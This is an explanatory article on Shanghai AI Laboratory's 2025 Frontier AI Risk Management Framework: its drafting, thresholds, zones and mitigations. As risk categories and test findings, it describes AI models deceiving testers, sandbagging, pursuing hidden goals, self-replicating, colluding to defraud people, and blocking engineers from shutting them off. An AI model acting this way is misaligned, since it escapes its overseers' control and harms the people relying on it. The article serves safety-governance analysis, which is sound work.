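# Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 Frontier AI Risk Management Framework: drafting, reception and force

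## What a frontier safety framework is, and who wrote this one

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is a guideline for organisations that build general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, published it in July 2025 to coincide with the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It addresses severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or escaping human control. The two organisations issued version 2.0 in July 2026. In November 2026, Concordia AI and the Chinese company Z.AI added a companion document for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

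A frontier safety framework is a recent type of document in which a developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if they cross specified thresholds. Titles vary ("responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework"), but most of these documents set rules only for the company that wrote them. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Frontier AI Risk Management Framework ("the Shanghai framework") is instead a template for other developers to adopt.

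### The if-then logic

A frontier safety framework makes conditional promises. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on the idea, gives the standard formula: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release, or even further development, until they are.

Suppose a company that sells a coding model publishes a rule in January. Before each release, its engineers will have the new model try to break into twenty well-defended practice networks. If it breaks into more than three without human help, the company will let only vetted security firms use it and will keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on isolated servers. The spring model breaks into one network, so the company releases it as usual. The autumn model breaks into six, but the vetting system isn't ready, so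 the company delays the release until it is. Because the company set the limit in January, it doesn't have to decide whether six is too many as the launch date approaches.

Much of the difficulty is in the testing. A model that fails a test might have passed with better prompts, some extra training or more tools, so testers have to work hard to get its best performance. A model can also pass merely because it memorised similar tasks from its training data. For the worst risks, nobody can run the real experiment, because it would mean asking volunteers to build and release a weapon. Developers mostly use easier stand-ins, such as questions about biology. A poor score on an easy test is reassuring, but a good score doesn't show that the model could do the real task. The Carnegie Endowment's answer is to leave a buffer by introducing safeguards when tests suggest that a dangerous capability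 is near, before anyone has shown that the model has it.

Somebody then has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* separates the capability threshold, which calls for closer scrutiny and stronger protection, from a later decision on whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. If a rival already sells an equally good break-in model to the public, the invented company could argue that its own model adds little danger. Developers disagree about whether to count risk in this marginal way or against a fixed historical baseline, and the Forum left the question open. It worries that marginal counting could lead to "risk creep", in which each developer points to the last one and the general level of danger rises. A fixed baseline avoids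 this, but it could hold back a careful company while careless ones go ahead.

### From METR's proposal to the Seoul commitments

The idea came from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was still called ARC Evals in 2023. Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy on 19 September of that year and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. METR published its general proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week later. It wanted each developer to name the capabilities that its current protections could not handle, the protections it was relying on, and the tests that would give early warning. It also wanted developers to be prepared to pause if a model exceeded the limits of those protections, and to let outsiders check whether they were keeping their commitments.

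Part of the appeal was political. People who want a moratorium on AI development and people who think the worry is premature can both accept such a policy, because it requires a pause only if tests find a danger. METR acknowledged that the argument holds only if the tests are accurate, and that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new. It also did not expect voluntary promises to be enough, or intend them to replace regulation. It suggested that in some scenarios a developer that had exhausted other ways of stopping dangerous rivals might keep building instead of pausing, provided it told its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

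OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, with a four-level risk scale that the company uses to decide whether it may release a model or continue developing it. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented Google DeepMind's version on 17 May.

Four days later, governments began asking for such frameworks. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which commits each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate countermeasures, and to explain how it chose those thresholds. The company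 must also say in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can bring the risk back under the threshold, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) emphasized its presence and included a welcoming statement from Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI. More companies signed later, and by early 2025 three of the signatories were Chinese.

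METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as updated in December 2025, lists twelve companies with published policies, none of them Chinese. Six of the original sixteen signatories, including IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu AI, were still missing from the list ten months after the deadline for publishing. All twelve policies described safeguards for released models, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in only eight.

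Legislators have since begun to require such frameworks. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) cite a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish and follow a framework of this kind, and a similar law in New York. In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and it too calls for risk tiers based on what a model can do.

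### The two authors

Shanghai AI Laboratory's founders unveiled it at the World AI Conference in July 2020. China University Jobs' *About Shanghai AI Laboratory* describes it as a "national-level new-type research institute". In the United States big technology companies drive AI development, while in China state-backed laboratories like this one are among the front-runners, according to the *Profile* of the laboratory by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. The laboratory builds its own models, including a general vision model called INTERN, which it presented in November 2021 with two universities and the company SenseTime (2021). It has also released several open-source platforms for other researchers. Its safety work includes published tests of how well language models resist attacks and whether they would help with weapons of mass destruction. Its director since July 2024 is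 Zhou Bowen, formerly chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and then head of AI research at the retailer JD.com. Zhou supports both building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) and putting strong guardrails around it. In his first speech as director he asked for a larger share of AI investment to go to safety. The laboratory is one of the developers that its own guideline is for, which is unusual for the author of a guideline.

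Concordia AI builds no frontier models. The companion for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a "mission-driven, independent social enterprise" that works on AI safety and governance, aiming to secure AI's benefits while preparing the world for catastrophic risks. Much of its work is connecting people. It runs an AI safety forum at the World AI Conference (Concordia AI, *Special Edition*, 2025) and writes an English-language newsletter about AI safety in China. The newsletter makes Concordia AI a useful source but also an awkward one, because foreign readers get a fair amount of what they know about Chinese AI safety from it, including some of what they know about its co-author, Shanghai AI Laboratory. For example, when MERICS credits the laboratory with spearheading technical safety research, it cites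 Concordia AI for that judgement.

### Chinese rules and pledges before July 2025

China already regulated AI heavily when the two organisations published their framework, but mostly for other dangers. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies to register any public AI service that could sway public opinion, and to pass a security assessment before release. To pass, a company must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate, deals fairly in commerce, respects individual rights, and is reasonably transparent and reliable. A national standard of April 2025 turned those aims into test criteria covering 31 categories of risk. Zhang and colleagues, who want China to require frontier safety frameworks, conclude that the existing rules mainly target harmful content and security problems and do little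 to prevent a catastrophe. But they think China could build on these rules, because a regulator that already requires tests before release could add harder ones.

Officials had begun to talk about larger dangers from AI. In February 2025 the government's revised National Emergency Response Plan put AI on a list of hazards to monitor, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, had gone further in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document first issued in September 2024, whose list of risks includes weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control. Despite the similar name, TC260's framework is separate from the Shanghai framework and has different authors.

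The nearest thing to a Chinese counterpart of the Seoul commitments came from industry. On 24 December 2024 seventeen companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance and Zhipu AI. The organiser was the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed association of companies. Its close partner is CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which serves the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology as a think tank. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) has a summary of the pledges. The companies promised to

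- give resources to dedicated safety teams;
- test their models rigorously, including by red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults;
- protect data better;
- secure the software and hardware that the models run on;
- be more open and allow outside oversight;
- advance research on frontier safety, particularly for AI agents and robots.

The testing pledge covers the period before a model's release as well as the rest of its life.

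The commitments provided no way to punish a company for ignoring them, but CAICT did follow up. It asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledges, including how their safety teams were structured and what data they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. Concordia AI took this as a sign of serious intent, which seems fair, although a request for reports doesn't show what the companies did.

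The larger difference from Seoul was in the thresholds. Concordia AI noted that the Seoul text puts more emphasis on defining critical thresholds. Signatories promised to test their models, but none of the pledges in Concordia's summary required them to decide in advance which result would stop a release. Under the same terms, the invented company would still have had its twenty practice networks, but no threshold of three.

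## How the framework was drafted and launched

### The AI-45° Law

The central idea of the Shanghai framework goes back to a proposal that Zhou Bowen, the new director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, made at the World AI Conference in July 2024. He proposed that AI should advance along a diagonal line on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one, so that each gain in capability would come with an equal gain in safety. Zhou named this the AI-45° Law.

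He presented it at venues including a forum that Concordia AI ran at the conference on 5 July. According to Concordia AI (2024), Zhou closed the forum by warning that malicious use, loss of control and systemic risks to society would all grow as AI became more powerful. Wang Yingchun, of the laboratory's governance research centre, told a panel there that safety and capability should advance at a ratio of about one to one.

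The law describes only how AI should develop, since Zhou's complaint was that safety lags far behind capability. Equal progress on both axes means something only if capability and safety have comparable units, and nobody has agreed on a unit for either. Rescaling one axis can move the same AI system from one side of the diagonal to the other. The law makes more sense as a demand about priorities, such as how to divide research money, than as a test a developer could run on a model.

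*"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (Xinhua Silk Road, 2025) also explains that progress may stray from the diagonal for a while but shouldn't stay below or above it for long, because that would hinder development and industrial use. Under the law, then, too much caution is a fault, as is too little. The thresholds in a frontier safety framework, by contrast, can slow a developer down but never require it to speed up.

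Several people at the 2024 forum either called for something like the framework or later worked on the tests that accompanied it. Duan Yawen of Concordia AI moderated a panel that included Shao Jing, the head of the laboratory's team for the safety of large models, and a year later both had leading roles in those tests. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, called for risk thresholds and early-warning mechanisms, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, wanted clear red lines for developing and using AI. Neither Concordia AI's account of the forum nor its account of the 2025 launch gives a date for the start of drafting.

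### The December 2024 paper

Zhou and three colleagues at the laboratory put the law in writing in a position paper dated 24 December 2024, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). They call the existing state of affairs "crippled AI". They complain that developers build a powerful model first and then patch weaknesses as people find them, one kind of attack at a time and without an overall plan.

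The paper has two short passages on red and yellow lines. It draws the red lines at the lower right of the graph, where capability is high, safety is low, and the results could be catastrophic and irreversible. Its examples come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings led by senior computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada. The yellow line is an early-warning threshold that a model would reach before a red line. A model below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while the developer of a model above it would need more rigorous assurance and stronger safety protocols.

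Yang and colleagues wrote that the yellow line should "complement and extend" policies such as Anthropic's. This is a fair description, because a threshold that triggers stricter safeguards follows the same if-then logic that METR and Anthropic had published in 2023. But they didn't put a number on either line, because they thought scientists would first have to agree on the nature of the risks and where the boundaries should be.

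It isn't entirely clear when the yellow and red lines were added to the diagonal. Concordia AI said in 2025 that Zhou had already suggested them at the 2024 conference. Its summary of his forum speech from the time mentions only the diagonal, though he may have mentioned the lines in another speech.

Most of the paper describes a "causal ladder" of techniques for making AI trustworthy. On the bottom rung, developers train a model to approximate human values. On the middle rung, they can inspect and correct its reasoning while it works. On the top rung, the model reflects on its own decisions and considers what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

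### What the framework kept and what it added

The July 2025 framework kept both lines and applied them to specific dangers. Concordia AI lists seven areas for which the framework sets red lines and early-warning indicators, and most have an obvious precursor among the paper's red lines.

| Red line in the December 2024 paper | Nearest area in the July 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Self-replication; uncontrolled autonomous AI research and development |
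| Assisting weapon development | Biological and chemical risks |
| Cyberattacks | Cyber offence |
| Deception | Strategic deception and scheming |
| Power-seeking | No area of its own |
| No equivalent | Persuasion and manipulation; collusion between AI systems |

The match is inexact in places. The weapons category has narrowed to biological and chemical weapons, and power-seeking could arguably come under scheming. Above the seven areas, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the laboratory's web page on the project, lists four broader categories of risk: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Zhou had warned of all of these except accidents at the 2024 forum.

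The larger addition was a procedure. The paper had the graph and the lines, but no steps that a company could follow in its regular work. The framework takes a developer through identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing and evaluating the risks, reducing them, and governing the whole process. It describes each risk by its deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability, a method it calls E-T-C analysis, and sorts models into green, yellow and red zones.

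The ladder seems to have influenced work other than the framework. Its top rung, the model that reflects on itself, has more in common with a reasoning model the laboratory announced at the same conference than with the framework's procedure.

The graph reappeared in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ("the risk analysis report"), a long technical report that applied the framework to 18 existing models. The report gave both axes units for the first time. It measured capability by a model's average score on general benchmarks, and safety by a separate score from each danger test.

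Some of the results support Zhou's complaint, with newer models scoring lower on safety for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. Other results show no simple pattern. In the self-replication test, an AI agent had to keep an overloaded online service running and could launch copies of itself to do so. Some of Alibaba's Qwen models, which were only moderately capable, made the most excess copies, while the more capable Claude models never made more than they needed.

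The team gave collusion no zone on the graph, because the danger depends on how many AI agents and people interact, not just on how capable one model is.

The laboratory went ahead without the scientific agreement that the paper had called for. The team suggested that a safety score below 0.8 in the tests for uncontrolled AI research should trigger an early warning, but conceded that current methods couldn't reliably define the red line. It described its thresholds in general as "preliminary references". That seems reasonable for a first attempt, as long as nobody treats the numbers as settled.

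### Who wrote it

The laboratory cites the framework as the work of "Shanghai AI Lab & Concordia AI", without naming individuals, and thanks Concordia AI for its partnership.

The risk analysis report, by contrast, gives a detailed list of who did what, though it is the laboratory's own publication. Zhou was scientific director, responsible for strategy and organisation. Shao Jing and Lu Chaochao were the overall technical leads, and Lu, like Zhou, had been one of the four people who wrote the December paper. Of the 36 people on the list, three worked for Concordia AI: Duan Yawen was one of five team leads, Wang Weibing was a core contributor and Guo Qi a contributor. The acknowledgements list four more people without describing what they did.

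The same acknowledgements credit Concordia AI, which builds no frontier models, with carrying out the biological and chemical evaluation. This evaluation produced one of the report's more worrying findings: the team could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, and many models combined a lot of potentially dangerous knowledge with weak safeguards. At the same conference, Concordia AI and a biosafety centre at Tianjin University also released a report on AI and the life sciences.

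The laboratory's web page, the risk analysis report and Concordia AI's account of the launch don't explain who proposed the framework, who drafted which part, or whether outside experts reviewed it. The laboratory may have contributed the AI-45° Law and the red and yellow lines, which its staff had already published, and Concordia AI, which follows foreign safety policies closely, may have contributed much of the procedure. This is a guess based on their earlier work. The partners may also have divided the work differently than they did on the risk analysis report.

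### When it came out

The risk analysis report became public before the conference. On 22 July 2025, Chen and colleagues submitted it to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals review them. They submitted a revised version on 26 July, the day the conference opened.

The framework must have existed in some form by 22 July, since the report's title names the framework. It may have been well advanced before then, because the team used its method to plan and interpret model evaluations that they finished on 10 July.

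The best-supported date for the framework's launch is 26 July 2025, when Zhou presented it, but the file may have gone online some days earlier. The risk analysis report cites version 1.0 only as "July 2025", with a link to a file on the laboratory's website, and the version history on the web page has no dates. Concordia AI counts the framework among the reports it released at the conference, which ran from 26 to 28 July.

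The framework was first presented at the conference, but readers of the risk analysis report could have learned of it four days earlier, when that report came out.

The version numbers are also easy to confuse because the laboratory uses the label F1 for the whole project. F1.5, the edition its web page marks as current, updates the test report with newer models, not the guideline, which reached version 2.0 in July 2026.

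### The launch

Zhou announced the framework in a keynote at the conference's plenary session on scientific frontiers. The laboratory had organised the session with a Shanghai district government and an academic alliance, and the speakers included a vice minister of science and technology. Most of the session was about building more capable AI and using it for science.

Zhou again argued that safety should improve with capability, this time proposing five capability levels with matching safety standards. At the fourth level, which he called "Architect", a system would outperform 99% of human experts in many fields. According to Concordia AI, he said it would need "evolutionary reflective capabilities" to be safe. This requirement is close to the top rung of the ladder in the December paper.

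He presented the framework as part of SafeWork, the laboratory's brand for its safety research, whose slogan is "Make Safe AI". SafeWork had four parts:

- F1, the framework, together with the risk analysis report;
- V1, a project on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should, here for code that AI agents have written;
- T1, a platform for training safe reasoning models that handle more than text;
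- R1, a reasoning model that the laboratory had trained to think about safety as it works.

The laboratory launched its guideline and its own new model, R1, on the same day and under the same brand. The 18 models in the risk analysis report came from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and none came from the laboratory. R1 may have come too late for the tests, which ended on 10 July, but the laboratory had been releasing other models for years.

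A framework for severe risks might have fitted better in another plenary that day, on development and safety. It was the conference's first main session ever to focus on AI safety, and Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton took part. The organiser was the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. At the session, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body, praised the AI-45° Law as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety.

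The main new document at that session was the revised set of industry commitments. The laboratory helped to present it, according to *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (Wang, 2025), a report for the technology site IT Home. The laboratory's name was therefore on two safety documents that day, the framework and the commitments, and only the commitments had company signatures.

Both documents competed for attention with the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which was released at the opening ceremony, where Premier Li Qiang spoke. The plan has 13 proposals for international cooperation, including risk assessments, shared platforms for safety testing and a system for exchanging information about threats. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) lists the plan among five launches but omits the framework. The omission proves little because the list covers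 only the opening ceremony.

On 1 August, less than a week after Zhou's keynote, Xinhua Silk Road ran a long article on the AI-45° Law and the laboratory's safety work. It covered causal reasoning, formal verification and tests of medical AI but did not mention the framework, apparently because the law was more newsworthy.

Even Concordia AI didn't include its own framework among the seven key takeaways that open its summary of the conference, though it did include the Action Plan and Hinton's meetings with Chinese officials. Most of the details of Zhou's keynote given here come from that summary. Concordia AI had a stake in the launch, but it at least doesn't seem to have exaggerated the framework's place at the conference.

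### Was it China's first?

In a list of its own new publications, Concordia AI calls the framework "China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI models". In its analysis of the keynote, Concordia AI describes it more cautiously as "a risk framework resembling frontier AI safety frameworks globally". On its web page, the laboratory describes the framework only as a structured approach to risks at the frontier of AI.

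Whether the claim holds up depends on how one reads the words "comprehensive", "severe" and "general-purpose". China already had documents on AI safety, and the laboratory had helped to draft one of them, TC260's requirements for generative AI. That document covers the safety of training data, the content a model produces and whether it refuses the questions it should refuse. These are mostly everyday problems, so the document doesn't seriously challenge the claim.

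The best candidate for an earlier comprehensive Chinese framework is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), which came out ten months before the Shanghai framework. It is comprehensive in the ordinary sense, and in some ways more so than the Shanghai framework. It covers AI in general, separates risks inherent in the technology from those that arise in its use, and matches them with technical and administrative measures. It also assigns tasks to many groups, including research institutions, companies, users, government agencies and industry associations. Its list of risks includes weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, so Concordia AI can't claim to have written the first Chinese framework that deals with severe risks.

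The TC260 document has about two pages of guidelines for developers of models and algorithms, and no chapter on thresholds or on when to halt development. A company could follow its advice and still not know which test result should stop a release. The industry commitments of December 2024 had the same gap. The AI-45° paper provided for thresholds but set out no procedure for them.

No Chinese company had filled the gap with a policy of its own either, as far as METR's list shows.

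The claim is therefore sound in a narrow form. Among these documents, the Shanghai framework was the first from China to combine thresholds for severe risks, tests for those risks and consequences for crossing the thresholds in one procedure for developers of general-purpose models. Calling it the "first comprehensive framework" without those qualifications understates TC260's contribution.

In September 2025, two months after the conference, TC260 issued version 2.0 of its own framework, which came closer to covering the same risks as the laboratory's. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read it as showing growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

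## What the framework asks a developer to do

The Shanghai framework has six stages: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. AI45Lab's *Publications* lists them in that order for the original document. According to Tse and colleagues, who built their companion for open-weight models around these stages, version 2.0 has the same six.

The framework treats analysis and evaluation as separate stages. During analysis, a developer gathers evidence about how dangerous a model might be. The developer then uses that evidence in the evaluation stage to place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. The zone determines which safeguards the model needs and how closely the developer has to supervise it.

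### Identifying the risks

A developer begins by listing the ways in which its model could contribute to severe harm. AI45Lab divides these into four families according to the threat source, meaning whoever or whatever sets off the harm. The same disaster can therefore belong to any of the families. A city might lose its electricity for a week in several ways:

- Misuse means that malicious people deliberately exploit a model to harm individuals, organisations or society. Criminals might use one to break into the control system of the power grid.
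- Loss of control means that one or more models come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. It can happen passively, as human oversight gradually weakens, or actively, when a model undermines the oversight. A model that manages the grid might block the engineers who try to switch it off.
- Accidents come from human operating errors or a model's misjudgements in critical infrastructure, where one failure can set off many others. The model might misread a sensor and disconnect a healthy power line.
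- Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI in a society whose laws, economy and institutions don't fit it. Every electricity company might come to rely on such models, until too few engineers knew how to restart the grid by hand.

Sorting risks by cause helps a developer choose a remedy. For example, checking customers' identities may keep criminals from using a model, but it does not prevent the model from misreading a sensor.

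At this stage the developer produces a list of scenarios, with a lot of freedom over what to include. AI45Lab offers scales of severity and likelihood so that different teams rank risks in the same way. Tse and colleagues point to ISO 31010, an international standard for risk assessment that covers reviews of existing evidence and systematic consultation of experts. They also mention threat modelling, working out step by step how an attack or a failure could happen. A developer who uses all of these could still miss an important scenario.

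The laboratory's team chose seven areas for its July 2025 tests. The descriptions in this table come from the risk analysis report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

| Area | Family | What the team looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Misuse | Finding hidden data on protected servers; turning a software weakness into a working attack |
| Biological and chemical risks | Misuse | Correcting faulty laboratory procedures; knowing hazardous facts, and refusing to share them |
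| Persuasion and manipulation | Misuse | Shifting the opinions of people or other models through dialogue |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Loss of control | Making dishonest statements under pressure; doing badly in tests on purpose |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Loss of control | Appearing to follow the developer's goal while secretly pursuing another |
| Self-replication | Loss of control | Copying itself to other machines without human supervision |
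| Collusion | Systemic | Several AI agents working together to defraud people |

The report explicitly places collusion among the systemic risks. The other placements follow from the definitions of the families.

The team had no test for accidents, perhaps because an accident depends so much on where somebody installs the model. A laboratory that tests a language model on its own servers can't easily find out what an electricity company will do with it.

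An area's name can also suggest a broader test than the one performed. For uncontrolled AI research, the team looked for hidden goals. An honest model that was brilliant at AI research could do well on such a test and still speed up the field faster than anyone could supervise it.

### Red lines and yellow lines

In the second stage, the developer sets red lines and yellow lines. A red line is an outcome the developer treats as unacceptable. A yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to such an outcome, and acts as an early warning. The risk analysis report takes both definitions from the method of version 1.0. Tse and colleagues define a red line the same way for version 2.0, and describe yellow lines as indicators that tell a developer to strengthen its safety and security measures.

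In their December 2024 paper, Yang and colleagues meant the yellow line to mark a level of ability. A threat scenario also includes who is using the model and where, which makes it more realistic but harder to check against a test score.

It is easy to confuse a dangerous capability in a model, such as being able to explain why a cell culture keeps dying, with an unacceptable outcome in the world, such as an epidemic. Many steps separate the two, and many of them have nothing to do with AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) warns that information alone may not be enough to create a biological threat, because a person also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. The Forum would therefore use its threshold for biological assistance mainly to decide when a developer should investigate further or add safeguards.

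Because red lines are outcomes, no developer can safely wait to observe one. In practice, a model has to count as crossing a red line when there is good evidence that it could cause the outcome. The risk analysis report uses the term this way, calling red lines "intolerable thresholds" and reporting whether models have crossed them, although none of the models had caused a catastrophe. Someone therefore has to infer from a model's behavior in a test what might happen outside it.

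### E-T-C analysis

The framework asks a developer to do that reasoning through E-T-C analysis, which describes each scenario under three headings. Tse and colleagues, who reuse the headings in their companion, define them as follows.

- Deployment environment (E) is the setting in which the model operates and the limits on it there. It includes the users, the local regulations, the infrastructure the model depends on, and any oversight.
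- Threat source (T) is the origin of the harm. It can be a malicious user, a fault in the model's own goals or training data, a human error, or behaviour that emerges when an AI system interacts with its surroundings.
- Enabling capability (C) is the set of abilities that make the scenario possible when the model runs without additional safeguards.

A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software is a useful tool when a bank's own security staff use it in the bank's isolated test network. If the developer puts the same model online for anyone to use and gives it access to the internet, an extortion gang can use it to attack a hospital. The model's capability is the same in both cases, but the risk is different because E and T have changed.

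The definition of C includes the words "without additional safeguards", so a developer can't describe a model as harmless just because a filter blocks its dangerous answers. The developer has to first ask what the model could do if somebody got past the filter, and then count the filter as a mitigation.

Tse and colleagues also tell developers to pay special attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, those that most directly determine whether the harm can happen. If a gang can already write a convincing ransom note but can't break into a hospital's computers, a model that writes better notes adds little risk.

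The framework gives no formula for combining the three headings. Tse and colleagues, whose adaptation adds a fourth heading for how well a society can absorb harm, recommend judging all the headings together instead of testing each one separately. The laboratory's team used numerical cut-offs in 2025 but called them preliminary.

METR's *pre frontier safety framework* takes a more mechanical approach. It lists benchmarks, each with a space for a maximum score, and a model counts as below the hazard thresholds only if it stays under every maximum. An outsider can check such a rule quickly. Its weakness is that the score is the same whether the developer plans to give the model to twenty hospitals or to the whole world. E-T-C analysis accounts for this difference, but two careful developers could fill in the headings identically and still disagree about whether the model had crossed a line.

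### Gathering the evidence

In the third stage, analysis, the developer finds out whether its model has crossed a yellow line. Tse and colleagues recommend doing this before development, before deployment and continuously afterwards. Before development there is no model to test, so the developer can only estimate the danger from its plans, such as the model's intended size and training data. Evidence gathered after release helps with the next model as well as the current one.

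AI45Lab recommends testing models with a mix of benchmarks, measurements and red teaming, including under hostile and unusual conditions. The developer decides how many tests are enough and how hard to push the model.

Some models are harder to assess because they behave differently in a test. The laboratory's team looked for deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, as part of its evaluation for scheming. Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that frontier models increasingly detect when they are in a test and exploit loopholes in it. A developer that finds little evidence of danger therefore has to consider whether the model underperformed deliberately.

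### The three zones

In the evaluation stage the developer turns the evidence into a decision. The zones have had slightly different descriptions in the two years:

| Zone | Version 1.0, according to the risk analysis report (2025) | The three zones in Tse and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Safe to deploy with standard measures |
| Yellow | Strengthened mitigations and controlled deployment | Enhanced safeguards and authorisation |
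| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both, until the developer has adequately reduced the risk | Extraordinary measures, such as restrictions on development and deployment |

Tse and colleagues recommend that a developer keep reducing a model's risk until it is acceptable, so a model can move from the red zone to yellow, or from yellow to green, as its safeguards improve.

Tse and colleagues write that a model in the yellow zone needs authorisation, but they don't say who has to give it. Version 2.0 provides for risk committees and review boards inside the company, so the most natural reading is that one of these bodies signs off. That would leave the decision with people who work for the company that wants to release the model. The risk analysis report also doesn't name who judges when a developer has "adequately" reduced the risk of a model in the red zone.

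Crossing a red line may stop a model's development but doesn't have to. The risk analysis report requires "suspension of development and/or deployment", so a developer whose model is in the red zone must suspend at least one of them, but could comply by keeping the model off the market while continuing to train it. The 2026 wording is looser, because "restrictions" can be milder than a suspension and "such as" makes them only examples.

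Suspending a model's release is reasonable for some risks. If the worry is that terrorists will use the model to make a weapon, keeping it from the public removes most of the danger, as long as nobody steals it. Suspension makes less sense for loss of control, because a model that can copy itself to other machines or deceive its testers is already a danger inside the company. Further training might increase that danger.

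The laboratory's team gave models a separate zone for each area except collusion, so the same model can be green for cyber offence and yellow for persuasion. A good result in one area shouldn't make up for a terrible one in another. Tse and colleagues apply this principle to open-weight models by suspending a release whenever a model crosses a red line in any area.

The July 2025 tests showed that a team can apply the scheme to real models. None of the 18 models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation.

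That last result is awkward for the scheme because the yellow-zone rules meant that most of the models needed stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, yet they were already in public use. Only five of the 18 were proprietary, so those in the yellow zone must have included models that anyone could download, whose deployment nobody can control. Either the developers should have held back much of what was then on the market, or the team had set the yellow line for persuasion too low.

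### Reducing and managing the risk

Mitigation, the fifth stage, depends on the zone. A model in the green zone needs only standard measures and monitoring. For the yellow zone, version 2.0 has a more specific set of tools, which Tse and colleagues summarise because most of them stop working once a developer has released a model's weights:

- identity checks on users, of the kind that banks call "know your customer";
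- restrictions on what users can send to the model through an API (a connection that lets other software use it), and on what it can send back;
- oversight of where and how customers deploy the model.

These tools fit well with E-T-C analysis. Identity checks narrow the range of threat sources, and oversight of deployment changes the environment. Restrictions on inputs and outputs make the underlying capability harder to access without changing it. A developer can therefore choose a tool according to which part of its scenario it most wants to change. Deciding how much each tool has to achieve still takes judgement.

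All three measures rely on customers reaching the model through the developer, and on the developer being able to withdraw it if something goes wrong. They are mostly aimed at misuse. An identity check won't help much when the model itself is the source of the threat, although oversight of deployment might.

Governance is the last stage listed, but it has to run alongside all the others. It is meant to ensure that the developer carries out the other stages, checks that they are working and updates them as the dangers change. In version 2.0 this means risk committees, review boards and clear lines of accountability within the company. AI45Lab recommends repeating the evaluations periodically and keeping a separate version of each assessment, which would let a company see how its judgements had changed.

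"Periodically" does not specify how often. Tse and colleagues have a more useful rule for open-weight models, which would work just as well for other models. They want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever a model's training data, training methods, architecture, tools or way of being released changes materially. A developer that gives an old chatbot the ability to run laboratory equipment could then no longer rely on its earlier tests.

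### A biology model, from its test scores to a release decision

A hypothetical company has trained a general-purpose model and plans to release it as a public chatbot and through an API. The model turns out to be very good at biology. It scores 86% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, where guessing would give about 25%. It also scores 83% on ProtocolQA, a test in the LAB-Bench collection that asks a model to fix faulty laboratory procedures. METR reports scores of 79% for human experts and 73% for o1-preview, a model that OpenAI released in 2024.

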